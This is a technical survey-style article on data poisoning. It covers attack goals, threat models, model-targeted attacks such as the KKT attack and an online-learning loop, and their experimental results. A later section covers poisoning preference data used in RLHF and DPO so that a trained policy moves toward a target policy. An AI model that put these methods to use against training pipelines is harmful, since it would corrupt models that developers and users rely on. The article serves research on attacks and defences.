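# Data poisoning: how attack goals are defined for parametric and instance-based learners

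## What data poisoning is, and the two kinds of learner it targets

In data poisoning, an attacker adds, changes or removes some of a machine-learning system's training examples so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers have studied the problem for well over a decade, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes work on systems from classical classifiers to large language models. Researchers define the attacker's goal in three ways: to make training produce a model the attacker chose, to lower accuracy in general, or to make the system give chosen outputs for certain chosen inputs. The choice of definition depends a good deal on how the system under attack stores what it has learned.

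### How training works, and where an attacker enters it

A training set is a list of examples. In classification, the subject of most work on poisoning, each example z pairs an input x with a label y: an email with the label "spam", say, or a photograph with the label "stop sign". A learner is a procedure that turns a training set into a rule for labelling new inputs, and researchers call the resulting rule a model. Many learners start from a rule of a set form that leaves some numbers open. Those numbers are the parameters, and θ stands for the whole list of them. A loss function ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the rule with parameters θ does on example z. Training then means choosing θ to minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

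(1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z₁) + ℓ(θ, z₂) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)]

Each example adds one term to this average. An attacker who adds an example therefore changes the quantity that training minimises, and usually the resulting parameters. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) pointed out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but may well be able to supply new data, for instance by leaving malware samples where security researchers collect them.

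Data poisoning differs from an evasion attack, in which the attacker leaves training alone and alters an input to the finished model, perhaps by changing a few pixels of an image. Attackers can also use poisoning to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. According to the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs. NIST uses a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks that tamper with the model's parameters directly.

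### Parametric, non-parametric and instance-based learners

A parametric learner reduces its training data to a fixed number of parameters. About the simplest example is the nearest-centroid classifier, which computes the mean (centroid) of each class's training examples and gives a new input the label of the class with the closest mean. Computing the means minimises average loss, because the mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance to the examples. With two classes and d features per input, the learner has 2d parameters, however many examples it trains on. Linear classifiers also have a fixed number of parameters. Meila (2023) notes in *What are NP models* that the number of coefficients in logistic regression does not change as the sample grows. Neural networks are parametric too, because the designer sets the number of parameters before training, though there may be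 billions of them.

A non-parametric learner is one whose complexity grows with the data. Despite the name, such learners can have many parameters, and both lecture notes from MIT (2025) and Raschka, in *Machine Learning FAQ*, warn students about this confusion. A decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, is non-parametric because more data can support more questions. Once the tree is built, though, it can classify inputs without the training examples.

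Instance-based learners are non-parametric learners that store the training examples and compare each new input with them. The standard example is k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), in which the user picks a number k and a distance measure. For a new input x, the classifier finds the k training examples closest to x and returns their most common label. Training only stores the data and does not minimise an average loss.

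The two kinds overlap somewhat. Support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible, are parametric in their linear form. With a non-linear kernel (a function that measures how similar two inputs are), the decision rule becomes a weighted sum over stored training examples, whose number can grow with the data. Biggio and colleagues designed their attack to work on both versions.

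Six points on a line are enough to compare the two main cases. Class A has examples at 0, 1 and 2, and class B has examples at 8, 9 and 10. The nearest-centroid classifier computes class means of 1 and 9 and puts the boundary halfway between them, at 5. For k-NN with k = 1, the boundary depends only on the closest examples from opposite classes, at 2 and 8, so it is also at 5. Trained on this clean data, the two classifiers agree on every input.

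### What the definition of an attack has to fix

A claim that a learner is vulnerable means little unless we know what the attacker knew, what they could do and to what extent, and what they were trying to achieve.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides an attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the training data, the model and the test inputs. It lists test inputs separately because some attacks only work when the attacker has the exact inputs in advance; an attack built around one photograph may not work on another photograph of the same thing. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the victim's training set. They called this assumption generally unrealistic, but justified it because it gives a worst case and a real attacker could substitute similar data. In most black-box poisoning attacks,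 the attacker uses such substitute data to train a stand-in model, poisons that model, and hopes the same examples harm the real one.

Then there is the matter of which changes to the data the attacker may make. The six points show the main options, along with what each does to the two classifiers:

| Change to the six points | Nearest-centroid boundary | 1-NN boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
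| Add an A at 6 | 5.625 | 7 |
| Replace the A at 2 with an A at 6 | 5.67 | 7 |
| Remove the A at 2 | 4.75 | 4.5 |
| Relabel the B at 8 as A | 6.125 | 8.5 |
| Move the B at 8 to 6, label unchanged | 4.67 | 4 |
| Add an A at 100 | 17.375, with the sides swapped | 5 and 55 |

The move from 8 to 6 is a clean-label attack if a human would still label the altered example B. Clean-label attackers cannot change the labels, which is a realistic assumption when the victim employs people to label the data. Most of the changes in the table sit near the gap, where 1-NN is sensitive, so the table is not evidence that 1-NN is more fragile than the nearest-centroid classifier. The stray A at 100 moves the mean of class A to 25.75, beyond the mean of class B, and the nearest-centroid classifier then labels every input below 17.375 as B, including the original A examples at 0, 1 and 2. The 1-NN classifier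 changes its answer only for inputs above 55.

Published threat models are more detailed than this. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) considers attackers who can shift features and labels only up to a set limit and, separately, attackers who can replace up to n examples with anything. In both cases, the order of the training examples is fixed. Other limits come from the application. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed an attacker who could write the body of an email but not its headers, and whose emails would always be labeled as spam in training.

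The budget is the number of examples the attacker may add or change. Authors report it in two ways that are easy to confuse. The poisoning ratio e divides the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones. The share divides it by the size of the whole training set. If there are n clean examples and e·n poisoned ones, the whole set has n(1 + e) examples, so

share = e·n / (n(1 + e)) = e / (1 + e)

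Nelson and colleagues could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless to most users by adding 101 emails to 10,000. The ratio of added to original emails is 1.01%, and the added emails' share of the total is 1.00%, a negligible difference. The difference grows as more examples are added. Adding one point to the six gives a ratio of 16.7% but a share of 14.3%, and a ratio of 100% is a share of only 50%. Counting examples can also make an attack look smaller than it is. The emails in this attack contained whole dictionaries, and when they made up 2% of the messages, they held more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

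Attacks also differ in their goal. The survey by Cinà and colleagues sorts them into indiscriminate attacks, which raise the error on test data in general, targeted attacks, which cause errors on particular inputs, and backdoors. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same three groups but mainly calls the indiscriminate kind "untargeted". Goals also differ in whether the attacker needs a specific wrong answer or would accept any. Nelson and colleagues pursued two of these goals with the same access to the same spam filter. Their dictionary attack pushed legitimate mail in general out of the inbox until the victim gave up on the filter. Their focused attack targeted a single expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam full of words the bid would probably contain.

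### Where the idea came from

The theory of learning from corrupted data is older than the attacks. In 1985 Leslie Valiant extended his model of learning from examples to allow errors, possibly made by an adversary with unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988, then proved a limit for almost any class of rules a learner might be given. To keep its error below ε whatever the distribution of the data, the learner needs the corrupted share to be smaller than ε/(1 + ε). By the conversion above, this means a poison-to-clean ratio below ε. For 90% accuracy, the corrupted share must be below about 9.1%. In their proof, the adversary makes two different rules look alike. Suppose the genuine examples that distinguish the rules appear with frequency ε in the clean data. If the adversary can add fake examples supporting the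 other rule just as often, the learner receives the same stream of data whichever rule is true and can only guess. NIST lists this work among the early evasion attacks, although the errors are in the training examples. Theorists are still refining such models. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares two of the harshest.

Practical attacks followed in computer security, and *Wild Patterns* (2017) dates the earliest to between 2006 and 2010. James Newsome and colleagues misled a system that generated signatures for detecting malware, Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters, and Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues used junk traffic to corrupt a detector of unusual network activity. The SVM attack of 2012 extended poisoning to a more complex learner by treating the choice of a poisoned example as an optimisation problem.

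### One optimisation problem, three costs

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, gave this problem a form general enough to hold most of the attacks above. Let D be the clean training set and M the learner, so that M(D) is the model it produces. Let B(D, k) be the collection of all training sets that the attacker can reach from D by adding, deleting or altering at most k examples. The attacker chooses a cost function C, which assigns every possible model a number, lower for models closer to what the attacker wants. The attack is then:

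minimise C(M(D′)) over all training sets D′ in B(D, k)

The budget is k, the permitted changes determine what belongs to B(D, k), and the goal is C. Ma and colleagues studied learners that add random noise to protect the privacy of people in the data, so their attacker minimises the average of C over the noise. If the learner has no randomness, the attacker minimises C itself.

The M in the middle makes the problem hard for most learners. To evaluate a candidate D′, the attacker has to know what training on it would produce, and training is itself a minimisation. Researchers call such a nested problem bilevel. Cinà and colleagues use this form for attacks on accuracy, where the attacker maximises loss on a clean validation set while the learner minimises loss on the poisoned training set.

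Ma and colleagues gave three examples of C, which correspond closely to the three definitions of the attacker's goal:

- In a parameter-targeting attack, C(θ) = ½‖θ − θ*‖², half the squared distance between the trained parameters θ and those of a target model θ*. This is a model-distance objective. On the six points, the attacker might want the nearest-centroid means to come out at 3 and 9 instead of 1 and 9.
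- In a label-targeting attack, C(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(θ, (xᵢ, yᵢ)), the average loss on m chosen inputs with the labels that the attacker wants them to have. The attacker might want inputs at 5.5 and 6 to count as A, and not care where the means end up.
- In a label-aversion attack, C(θ) = −(1/m) Σ ℓ(θ, (xᵢ, yᵢ)), where the yᵢ are now the true labels. The minus sign turns minimising cost into maximising error.

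The last formula covers more than one goal, depending on its inputs. It is an overall-error objective when the inputs are a large sample of ordinary test data, but with a single input it describes an attacker who wants only one particular mistake.

Writing the three attack goals as one problem sometimes lets a defender prove something about all of them together. Ma and colleagues studied learners that satisfy differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. They derived bounds that depend on the sign of the cost C but not on what C measures. Suppose that the factor is exp(0.1), or about 1.1, and the attacker changes ten examples. Then a cost that is never negative, such as distance to a target model or loss on forced labels, keeps at least 37% of its clean value. In a label-aversion attack, the average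 loss can grow at most 2.7-fold. The protection weakens exponentially as the attacker changes more examples, so it is useful only against small attacks.

### Why nearest neighbours invite a different score

The formula C(θ) requires a learner with parameters θ. Because k-NN is non-parametric, Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, score an attack by its effect on a target pool, a set of inputs whose predictions the attacker wants to control. The score, which they call the success rate, is the number of inputs in the pool that receive the desired label. They contrast this with most earlier work on parametric learners, which by their account scored an attack by the distance between the learned model and a target model.

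The table of the six points shows why that is a good reason. However an attacker poisons the nearest-centroid classifier, short of deleting a whole class, it still consists of two means, which can be subtracted from the two means of a target model. The 1-NN classifier has no fixed-length list to compare with a target, since adding a single A at 100 changes the number of boundaries from one to two. Treating the stored examples as the parameters would not help much, because the target model would then be a training set, and distance from it would mostly measure how much of that set the attacker had managed to write. That distance can also be large when no predictions have changed. For example, deleting the A at 0 changes the stored data but none of the 1-NN classifier's predictions. It is more sensible to compare two nearest-neighbour classifiers by counting the inputs on which they disagree,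 which is already a score on predictions.

The success rate also fits into the general problem. Let M(D′) be a rule for labelling inputs, with or without parameters, and let the loss be 0 when the rule gives the label the attacker wants and 1 otherwise. The label-targeting cost is then the share of the pool that does not get the attacker's desired label, which equals one minus the success rate, written as a fraction.

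The contrast is probably too sharp as a description of the field. Biggio and colleagues scored their attack on SVMs, including linear ones, by validation error and never named a target model. Cinà and colleagues sorted around 45 attacks in computer vision, nearly all on parametric learners, under headings that also concern predictions rather than parameters. So distance to a target model is one of the established ways to score attacks on parametric learners. It is also the only one of the three that does not carry over to k-NN. One can count wrong predictions for a linear classifier or for k-NN, but to measure how far a k-NN classifier is from a target model, one would first have to decide what its parameters are.

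## The goal as a chosen model

A nearest-centroid classifier has parameters, the class means, so an attacker can choose the values that training should produce. In the six-point example, class A is at 0, 1 and 2 and class B is at 8, 9 and 10. The attacker might want to move class B's mean from 9 to 5, which would move the boundary from 5 to 3. If inputs can lie anywhere on the line, one added example is enough. The three clean class B examples sum to 27, and four examples with a mean of 5 must sum to 20, so the attacker adds a class B example at −7.

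Most real features have a permitted range, though. A pixel, for example, can't be darker than black. If inputs must lie between 0 and 10, the attacker needs more examples. With m added, class B has 3 + m examples that must sum to 5(3 + m). The original three sum to 27, so the poison must sum to 5m − 12. For one or two added examples that sum is negative, which is impossible with inputs between 0 and 10. For three it is 3, so the attacker can add three Bs at 1, or Bs at 0, 1 and 2, which are copies of class A's examples with the wrong label.

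The calculation did not use the attacker's reason for wanting a mean of 5. The poison would be the same whether they wanted an input at 4 to be classified as B or had some other aim.

### One method for any purpose

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) used this independence to argue for the model-distance objective in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*. An attacker may want general errors, a single mistake, or errors on a subpopulation, such as one family of malware. Researchers who optimise the poison directly have to adapt the attack to each purpose. Most of these attacks also improve the poison by small gradient steps, which often get stuck at a poor solution that no small step improves. If the attacker first chooses a target model that serves the purpose, the remaining problem is always to find training examples that produce this model. Researchers can then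 also measure how close an attack has come to the target model, and prove how many examples a given target requires.

The drawback of a target model is that it usually requires more than the attacker needs. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes poisoning more loosely, as making the trained model satisfy a stated condition, for example that one input receives one label. Many models may satisfy the condition, and an attacker who commits to one rules out the others. If the attacker on the six points only wants an input at 4 to count as B, adding one B at 0 is enough, because it moves the class mean to 6.75 and the boundary to 3.875. Requiring a mean of exactly 5 triples the number of added points. Supporters of the approach can reply that this attacker chose a bad target, and much of the later evidence is about how to choose a better one.

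### Poisoning as teaching

The idea of working backwards from a model to its training data came partly from education. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defined machine teaching as the problem of finding an optimal training set for a given learning algorithm and a given target model. In the same year, Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, put an attacker in the teacher's place. Their attacker starts from an original training set D₀ and solves

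minimise R(θ_D) + E(D, D₀) over the permitted training sets D,

where θ_D is the model trained on D. The risk R plays the part of the cost C in Ma and colleagues' general problem, and is typically the distance to a target model θ*. The effort E measures how much the attacker has changed the data. An attacker who wants to avoid notice will accept a slightly worse model in exchange for smaller changes.

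This is again a bilevel problem, and bilevel problems are NP-hard in general. Mei and Zhu made theirs manageable with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that hold at the solution of a constrained minimisation. If the learner's objective is convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), any model that satisfies the equations is a solution. The attacker can therefore replace "θ_D minimises the loss on D" with the equations themselves. The equations also determine how the parameters change when the data change slightly. The attacker uses this to adjust the data by a small amount, retrains the model, and repeats.

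Mei and Zhu tried the method on three small problems. In one, the data described 1,600 wines by 11 measurements, and the attacker wanted a linear SVM to treat alcohol as the only measurement that mattered for quality. They took the target weights from a second SVM trained on labels that depended on alcohol alone. Their attack brought the risk to zero with an effort of 370, against 515 for a naive attack that moved every wine just far enough to fit the target. In another, the attacker wanted a spam filter trained on 4,601 emails to ignore the word "credit". The optimised attack needed an effort of 232, against 390 for erasing the word from the data.

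In the third problem, the best attack depends on how effort is defined. Records of a Wisconsin lake from 1900 to 2000 show the number of frozen days falling by about 0.1 a year, and the attacker wants to hide this trend by altering the recorded counts. The best attack spreads its alterations across the record if effort is the sum of squared changes, but falsifies a single year if effort is the sum of absolute changes. The attacker has no complete target model and only wants one parameter to change sign, so Mei and Zhu's formulation is already broader than the model-distance objective.

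These attackers altered existing examples, and in the first two problems they could alter all of them. The effort scores therefore do not measure how many examples an attacker would have to control.

### The KKT attack and its two distinct points

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) completely separates choosing a target model from finding the poisoned data. Poisoned data affect the test error only through the trained parameters, which depend on the data in a complicated way. The attack therefore first uses a fast heuristic to pick "decoy parameters" that would do the desired damage, then searches for data that would make the learner arrive at them. It is called the KKT attack, after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions used in the second stage.

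When training has minimised a smooth loss, the gradients from all the examples, plus that of any penalty on large parameters, sum to zero. The attacker knows the target and the clean data, so can calculate exactly what the poison must cancel without retraining anything. On the six points, with the target mean at 5, the clean B examples lie 3, 4 and 5 to the right of it, so the poison has to contribute 12 to the left. A single B at −7 is enough. If inputs cannot go below 0, each poison example contributes at most 5, so the attacker needs at least 12/5 = 2.4 examples, which means three.

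The result behind the attack, as Suya and colleagues summarise it, is that in binary classification any classifier produced by n poisoned examples can also be produced by n or fewer examples with only two distinct values, one in each class. The reason is easiest to see with the hinge loss, which linear SVMs use. It equals max(0, 1 − y θ·x), where the label y is +1 or −1, so it is zero for any example far enough on the correct side of the boundary that y θ·x is at least 1. Poisoned examples for which y θ·x exceeds 1 contribute no gradient, so the attacker can drop them. An example with positive loss contributes −y x, so five such examples of one class contribute the same total as five copies of their average. The average has positive loss too, because all the positive-loss inputs of one class lie on one side of a plane. It is also a valid input if the only constraint is that each feature stays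 within a range. Replacing the remaining examples in each class with copies of their average leaves two distinct points. In the opening example, the three Bs at 1 are copies of the average of the Bs at 0, 1 and 2.

This reduces a search over thousands of examples to a search over two, plus the number of copies of each. For the hinge loss, the search is a convex problem that the attacker can solve quickly. But the method covers only losses that depend on the margin y θ·x, and the attacker has to fix the number of poisoned examples before starting. The second stage also cannot correct a poor choice of target parameters in the first. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the attack's success depends on these parameters.

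### Adding one example at a time

Suya and colleagues kept the two stages and replaced the second with a simple loop. The attacker starts with the clean data Dc, a target model θp and no poison, and then does the following:

1. Train a model θt on the clean data and all the poison so far.
2. Among all permitted inputs and labels, find the example (x, y) with the largest value of ℓ(θt; x, y) − ℓ(θp; x, y).
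3. Add that example to the poison and go back to step 1.

Step 2 selects the example that the current model fits worst compared with the target model. Adding it to the training data moves the next trained model towards the target. The attacker can stop when the budget runs out, accuracy has fallen far enough, or the model is close enough to the target. The attacker does not need to know in advance how many examples this will take.

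On the six points, with squared distance to the class mean as the loss and inputs between 0 and 10, the attacker first adds a B at 0, which lowers the mean from 9 to 6.75. A second 0 lowers it to 5.4, and a third overshoots the target of 5, giving 4.5. The example that counts most against the model is then a B at 10, which raises the mean to 5.29. After that the attacker alternates between 0 and 10, and after nine additions in total the mean is 4.75. The loop gradually approaches 5, although three examples at 1 would reach it exactly, because it always picks the example with the greatest immediate effect, and in this problem that is always an extreme one.

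The largest loss difference also serves as the measure of distance between models:

D(θ₁, θ₂) = max over all (x, y) of [ℓ(θ₁; x, y) − ℓ(θ₂; x, y)]

Suya and colleagues call this the loss-based distance, and say that θ₁ is ε-close to θ₂ if the distance is at most ε. It compares the models' behavior instead of their parameters. It is not a metric in the mathematical sense, because the distance from one model to another can differ from the distance back. For example, between class means of 9 and 5, the distance is 56 in one direction (81 − 25, at input 0) and 24 in the other (25 − 1, at input 10). This matters less for the hinge loss with bounded parameters and inputs, because closeness in one direction implies closeness in the other, up to a constant factor, and also implies that the parameters are close.

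### Why the loop approaches the target

Theorem 1 of the paper gives an upper limit on the distance after T additions:

ε = [α(T) + L(θp; Dc) − L(θc; Dc)] / (γT)

Here L is the total loss on the clean data, θc is the model trained on clean data alone, and γ is a positive constant that depends on the target and the learner. The remaining term, α(T), comes from the theory of online learning, in which a player commits to a model in each round before seeing the example used to score it. The player's regret is their total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, and α(T) is an upper limit on this regret.

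The proof treats the victim as this player. Retraining on everything so far is a strategy called follow-the-leader, whose regret grows only like log T under suitable conditions. Since the target is one of the single models available in hindsight, the victim's total loss can exceed the target's by at most α(T). In each round, the attacker picks the example that makes the victim's loss exceed the target's by as much as possible. This largest possible excess is exactly the loss-based distance between that round's model and the target. If the total of the T excesses grows only like log T, at least one of them must be no bigger than about (log T)/T. The two L terms appear because the clean data form the first round, in which the clean model does better than the target.

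So the guarantee applies to the best model reached during the attack, which may not be the last one. With the six points, for instance, the third example moved the mean from 5.4 to 4.5, and the loss-based distance rose from 4.16 to 5.25.

In the paper's abstract, the distance shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of poisoned examples, but in the remark after the theorem and the proof in the appendix, it shrinks as (log T)/T. The rate to use is (log T)/T, because it is the one proved. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples divides (log T)/T by about 7.5 and 1/√T by only about 3.2. The appendix also includes a term, omitted from the main text, for the difference in regularisation penalty between the target and the clean model. This term does not grow with T, so the rate stays the same.

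The logarithmic rate requires either a convex loss that cannot change too steeply and a strongly convex penalty on the parameters, or a strongly convex loss. The target must also be attainable, meaning that some training set would produce it. For example, a mean of −1 is unattainable if all inputs lie between 0 and 10. Even an attainable target can be impossible to reach if the poisoning ratio is too low.

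### How many examples a target requires

Theorem 2 works from the other side and gives a minimum. Leaving out regularisation, the number of poisoned examples needed to produce θp exactly is at least

[L(θp; Dc) − L(θ; Dc)] / max over (x, y) of [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θp; x, y)]

for every other model θ. The learner picks whichever model has the lowest total loss. On the clean data, θ has a lead over θp equal to the top line. One poisoned example can reduce that lead by at most the bottom line. If the attacker adds fewer examples than the ratio of the two, θ still has the lower loss and the learner will not choose θp. The full theorem adds the penalty terms to both lines.

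Each choice of θ gives a valid lower bound, and the attacker or defender can use the largest. In the opening example, comparing the target mean of 5 with the clean mean of 9 gives 48/56, or about 0.86, which shows only that the attacker needs at least one example. Comparing it with means just above 5 gives values approaching 2.4, which rounds up to the correct answer of three. In practice, Suya and colleagues run their loop and compute the bound for every intermediate model. They do this only for SVMs, because for logistic regression they cannot be sure they have found the true maximum in the denominator.

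### What the experiments found

The experiments tested the attack on three binary classification tasks. Adult is a set of census records in which the learner predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. MNIST 1–7 contains handwritten 1s and 7s, and Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a neural network. The Adult records were grouped into 20 clusters, and the attack was aimed at the low-income people in three of them, one cluster at a time. Each target model labelled everyone in the chosen cluster as high-income. On the other two tasks, the target models had a chosen overall error. The KKT attack received the same target models and the same number of examples.

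The table shows selected results. "Accuracy left" is measured on the attacked cluster for Adult and on all test data for the other tasks. The clean models scored 100% on the chosen clusters and between 98.5% and 99.1% on MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish.

| Task and learner | Clean examples | Target | Examples added | Poisoning ratio | Lower bound | Accuracy left, Suya and colleagues | Accuracy left, KKT attack |
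|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, SVM | 15,682 | all of cluster 0 wrong | 1,866 | 11.9% | 1,667 | 0.5% | 15.4% |
| Adult, logistic regression | 15,682 | all of cluster 1 wrong | 1,630 | 10.4% | none | 0.5% | 95.8% |
| MNIST 1–7, SVM | 13,007 | 5% error | 1,737 | 13.4% | 874 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| MNIST 1–7, SVM | 13,007 | 10% error | 5,458 | 42.0% | 3,850 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| MNIST 1–7, SVM | 13,007 | 15% error | 6,192 | 47.6% | 4,904 | 85.9% | 82.7% |
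| MNIST 1–7, logistic regression | 13,007 | 15% error | 3,907 | 30.0% | none | 87.1% | 97.1% |
| Dogfish, SVM | 1,800 | 10% error | 32 | 1.8% | 15 | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| Dogfish, SVM | 1,800 | 30% error | 169 | 9.4% | 83 | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Dogfish, logistic regression | 1,800 | 30% error | 181 | 10.1% | none | 72.5% | 99.5% |

The clearest difference is on logistic regression, where the KKT attack barely works. With the logistic loss, its search for poison points is no longer convex and seldom finds a good solution. Step 2 of the loop also involves a non-convex search, but a much easier one.

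On SVMs, the loop's advantage is smaller than the first row suggests. The KKT attack left 15.4% accuracy on cluster 0 with 1,866 examples, but only 1.1% with four-fifths as many. The loop left 2.7% at that smaller budget. Suya and colleagues attribute the KKT attack's erratic results across budgets to its attempt to reproduce the target exactly with too few examples. On MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, the two attacks do about equally well against SVMs, and the KKT attack does more damage in the 15% case. The loop has a more consistent advantage in getting closer to the target. On cluster 0, its final distance from the target was less than 2% of the KKT attack's, whether measured by loss or by parameters.

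The lower bounds in the table are for the model that the attack produced, which was close but not identical to the original target. On Adult, the attack used only 12% more examples than the lower bound, so no attack could produce that model with many fewer. On Dogfish, and for the 5% target on MNIST 1–7, it used about twice the lower bound, so either a more efficient attack exists or the bound is too low.

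### What the large budgets measure

To raise an SVM's error on MNIST to about 14%, the attacker had to add enough poisoned examples to make up 32% of the final training set. Few real attackers control that much data, so at face value the result is reassuring for a defender.

But these budgets are the amounts of poison needed to get close to one particular model, and a good part of that poison adds little damage. With the 10% target, accuracy had already fallen to 90.9% after three-fifths of the poison. The remaining 2,180 or so examples lowered it by another 0.7 percentage points and mostly brought the learned model closer to the target.

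The choice of target matters even more. The standard heuristic, from the KKT attack, takes training examples that the clean model fits poorly, flips their labels, adds several copies of them to the clean data, and trains on the result. The target comes from a crude poisoning attack, much as Mei and Zhu's targets came from doctored data. The heuristic tries several versions and keeps one with low loss on the clean data. Suya and colleagues improved it by updating the model as they selected the poorly fitted examples. In a separate comparison on MNIST 1–7, the old target with about 15% error took 6,762 poisoning examples to reach, and the new one took 3,206. For the 10% targets, the number fell from 5,810 to 2,432. The old and new targets had nearly the same test accuracy, but the new ones had lower loss on the clean data, and Theorem 1 predicts that such targets take fewer poisoning examples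 to reach.

Attackers also do better when they aim for a worse model than they need. With an improved 15% target and a poisoning ratio of 15% (about 1,950 examples), the SVM's accuracy fell to 88.6%, which is more damage than the earlier attack did with 5,458 examples and a 10% target. At the same 15% ratio, the min-max attack, the best attack without a target model, left accuracy at 93.9%. A well-chosen target model can therefore produce a stronger attack than optimising the damage directly, as supporters of target models claim.

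The lower bounds also depend on which target model was chosen. On Adult, a later experiment chose clusters by the same rule but selected target models that did worse on the cluster and still fit the rest of the data fairly well. The attack then reduced accuracy on cluster 0 to 0% with 1,252 examples, well below the proven minimum of 1,667 in the table. That minimum applies to producing one particular model that mislabels the cluster, and other models that mislabel it can be produced with fewer examples. A defender who read the bound as the least poison that could harm this group would overestimate the number of examples needed by at least 33%.

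Even with a well-chosen target, difficulty varies a lot within one dataset, so a single figure for a model's vulnerability would hide most of the variation. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* ran the same attack loop against an SVM on 4,338 subpopulations of Adult, defined by attributes such as marital status and occupation, and stopped each attack once the model mislabelled half the group. The clean model already met that condition for 1,602 of them. It classified both people who had never married and divorced craft and repair workers perfectly, but the attack needed 1,490 examples for the first group and 281 for the second. In two-dimensional simulations, groups at the edge of a cluster were easy to attack, and groups in the middle were hard because a model that misclassified them would also misclassify their neighbours. The best predictor of difficulty was the loss difference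 between the target and the clean model.

### What the guarantees leave out

The attacker in these experiments has white-box access and can add examples with any features and any label, which makes this a worst case. Mei and Zhu called full knowledge of the learning algorithm a strong assumption and a starting point. Suya and colleagues also left out defences, which could restrict the inputs available in step 2 and so raise the number of examples needed. A minimum proved for an unrestricted attacker still holds for a restricted one, but the number of examples that sufficed in these experiments may well be too low for an attacker who has to guess the training data or get past a filter.

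Convexity is the more serious limit, because the losses of neural networks are not convex. The loop was tested on a small three-layer network, to make it classify 1s as 7s. Results varied so much with the starting weights and the batching of the data that the weights were fixed and batching was dropped. The attack still failed. The measured loss difference shrank as intended, but accuracy on the 1s fell by less than 2%, even when there were more than half as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Closeness to the chosen model therefore did not make the attack succeed in this case, and the reason remained unexplained. A modified version worked on this network, but its results remained erratic on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

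### Target models since 2025

Recent work has applied this approach to systems that choose actions, where the natural target is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies two ways of training a model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first learns a reward function from the choices and then trains a policy to earn high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy directly. The attacker aims to bring the trained policy within ε of a target policy by adding as few fake comparisons as possible.

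Nika and colleagues derived upper bounds on the number of comparisons for both methods, and a lower bound for DPO. When the attacker supplies all the data, the number for DPO is roughly

(λ / 0.28) · (‖θ† − θμ‖ − √ε′)²

where θ† and θμ are the parameters of the target policy and of the reference policy that training starts from, λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference, and ε′ is the tolerance in parameter space. When the tolerance is small, doubling the distance to the target roughly quadruples the cost. The further the target is from the reference policy, the more resistant DPO becomes relative to RLHF. The poison is again very simple: for RLHF, it consists of copies of a single comparison.

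It is unclear how far these results apply to real language models. The theory assumes that rewards and policies are built from linear functions of fixed features, and that the attacker can find a pair of outputs with any feature difference they want. The lower bound for DPO is also reduced by the number of clean comparisons, so with a large clean dataset it can drop below zero and become uninformative.

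*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines whether an attacker can make a learner follow a target policy in nearly all episodes with limited total corruption of its rewards. In linear Markov decision processes, a standard simplified model of sequential decisions, the answer depends on the optimal value of a convex program. If that value is negative, any successful attack on a standard learning algorithm requires total corruption that grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes. The attacker can solve the program before corrupting any rewards.

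There is no comparable theory for neural networks, but Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, measured how much weaker an attack is when the attacker poisons the data instead of installing the target model directly. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after each action, which an agent can use to plan. The attacker first searches for a world model that leads to bad plans while its predictions stay close to reality, then alters up to 10% of 5,000 recorded transitions so that the gradients from fine-tuning point towards that target. On a task in which a simulated humanoid walks, the clean agent scored 868. Installing the target model cut the score to 307, but poisoning the data cut it only to 775, about a sixth of the drop. Random alterations cut it to 826.

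Hu and colleagues deliberately accepted part of the shortfall by choosing settings that kept the altered data inconspicuous; looser settings did more damage. They also found that some harmful targets are harder to reach through data than others, but the target is chosen in their first stage without accounting for this. A model that falls short of its target does not always do less harm. On a simulated soccer task, the agent with poisoned data scored 1,479 and the agent with the target installed scored 1,555, though the difference is smaller than the spread between runs.

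## The goal as damage to overall accuracy

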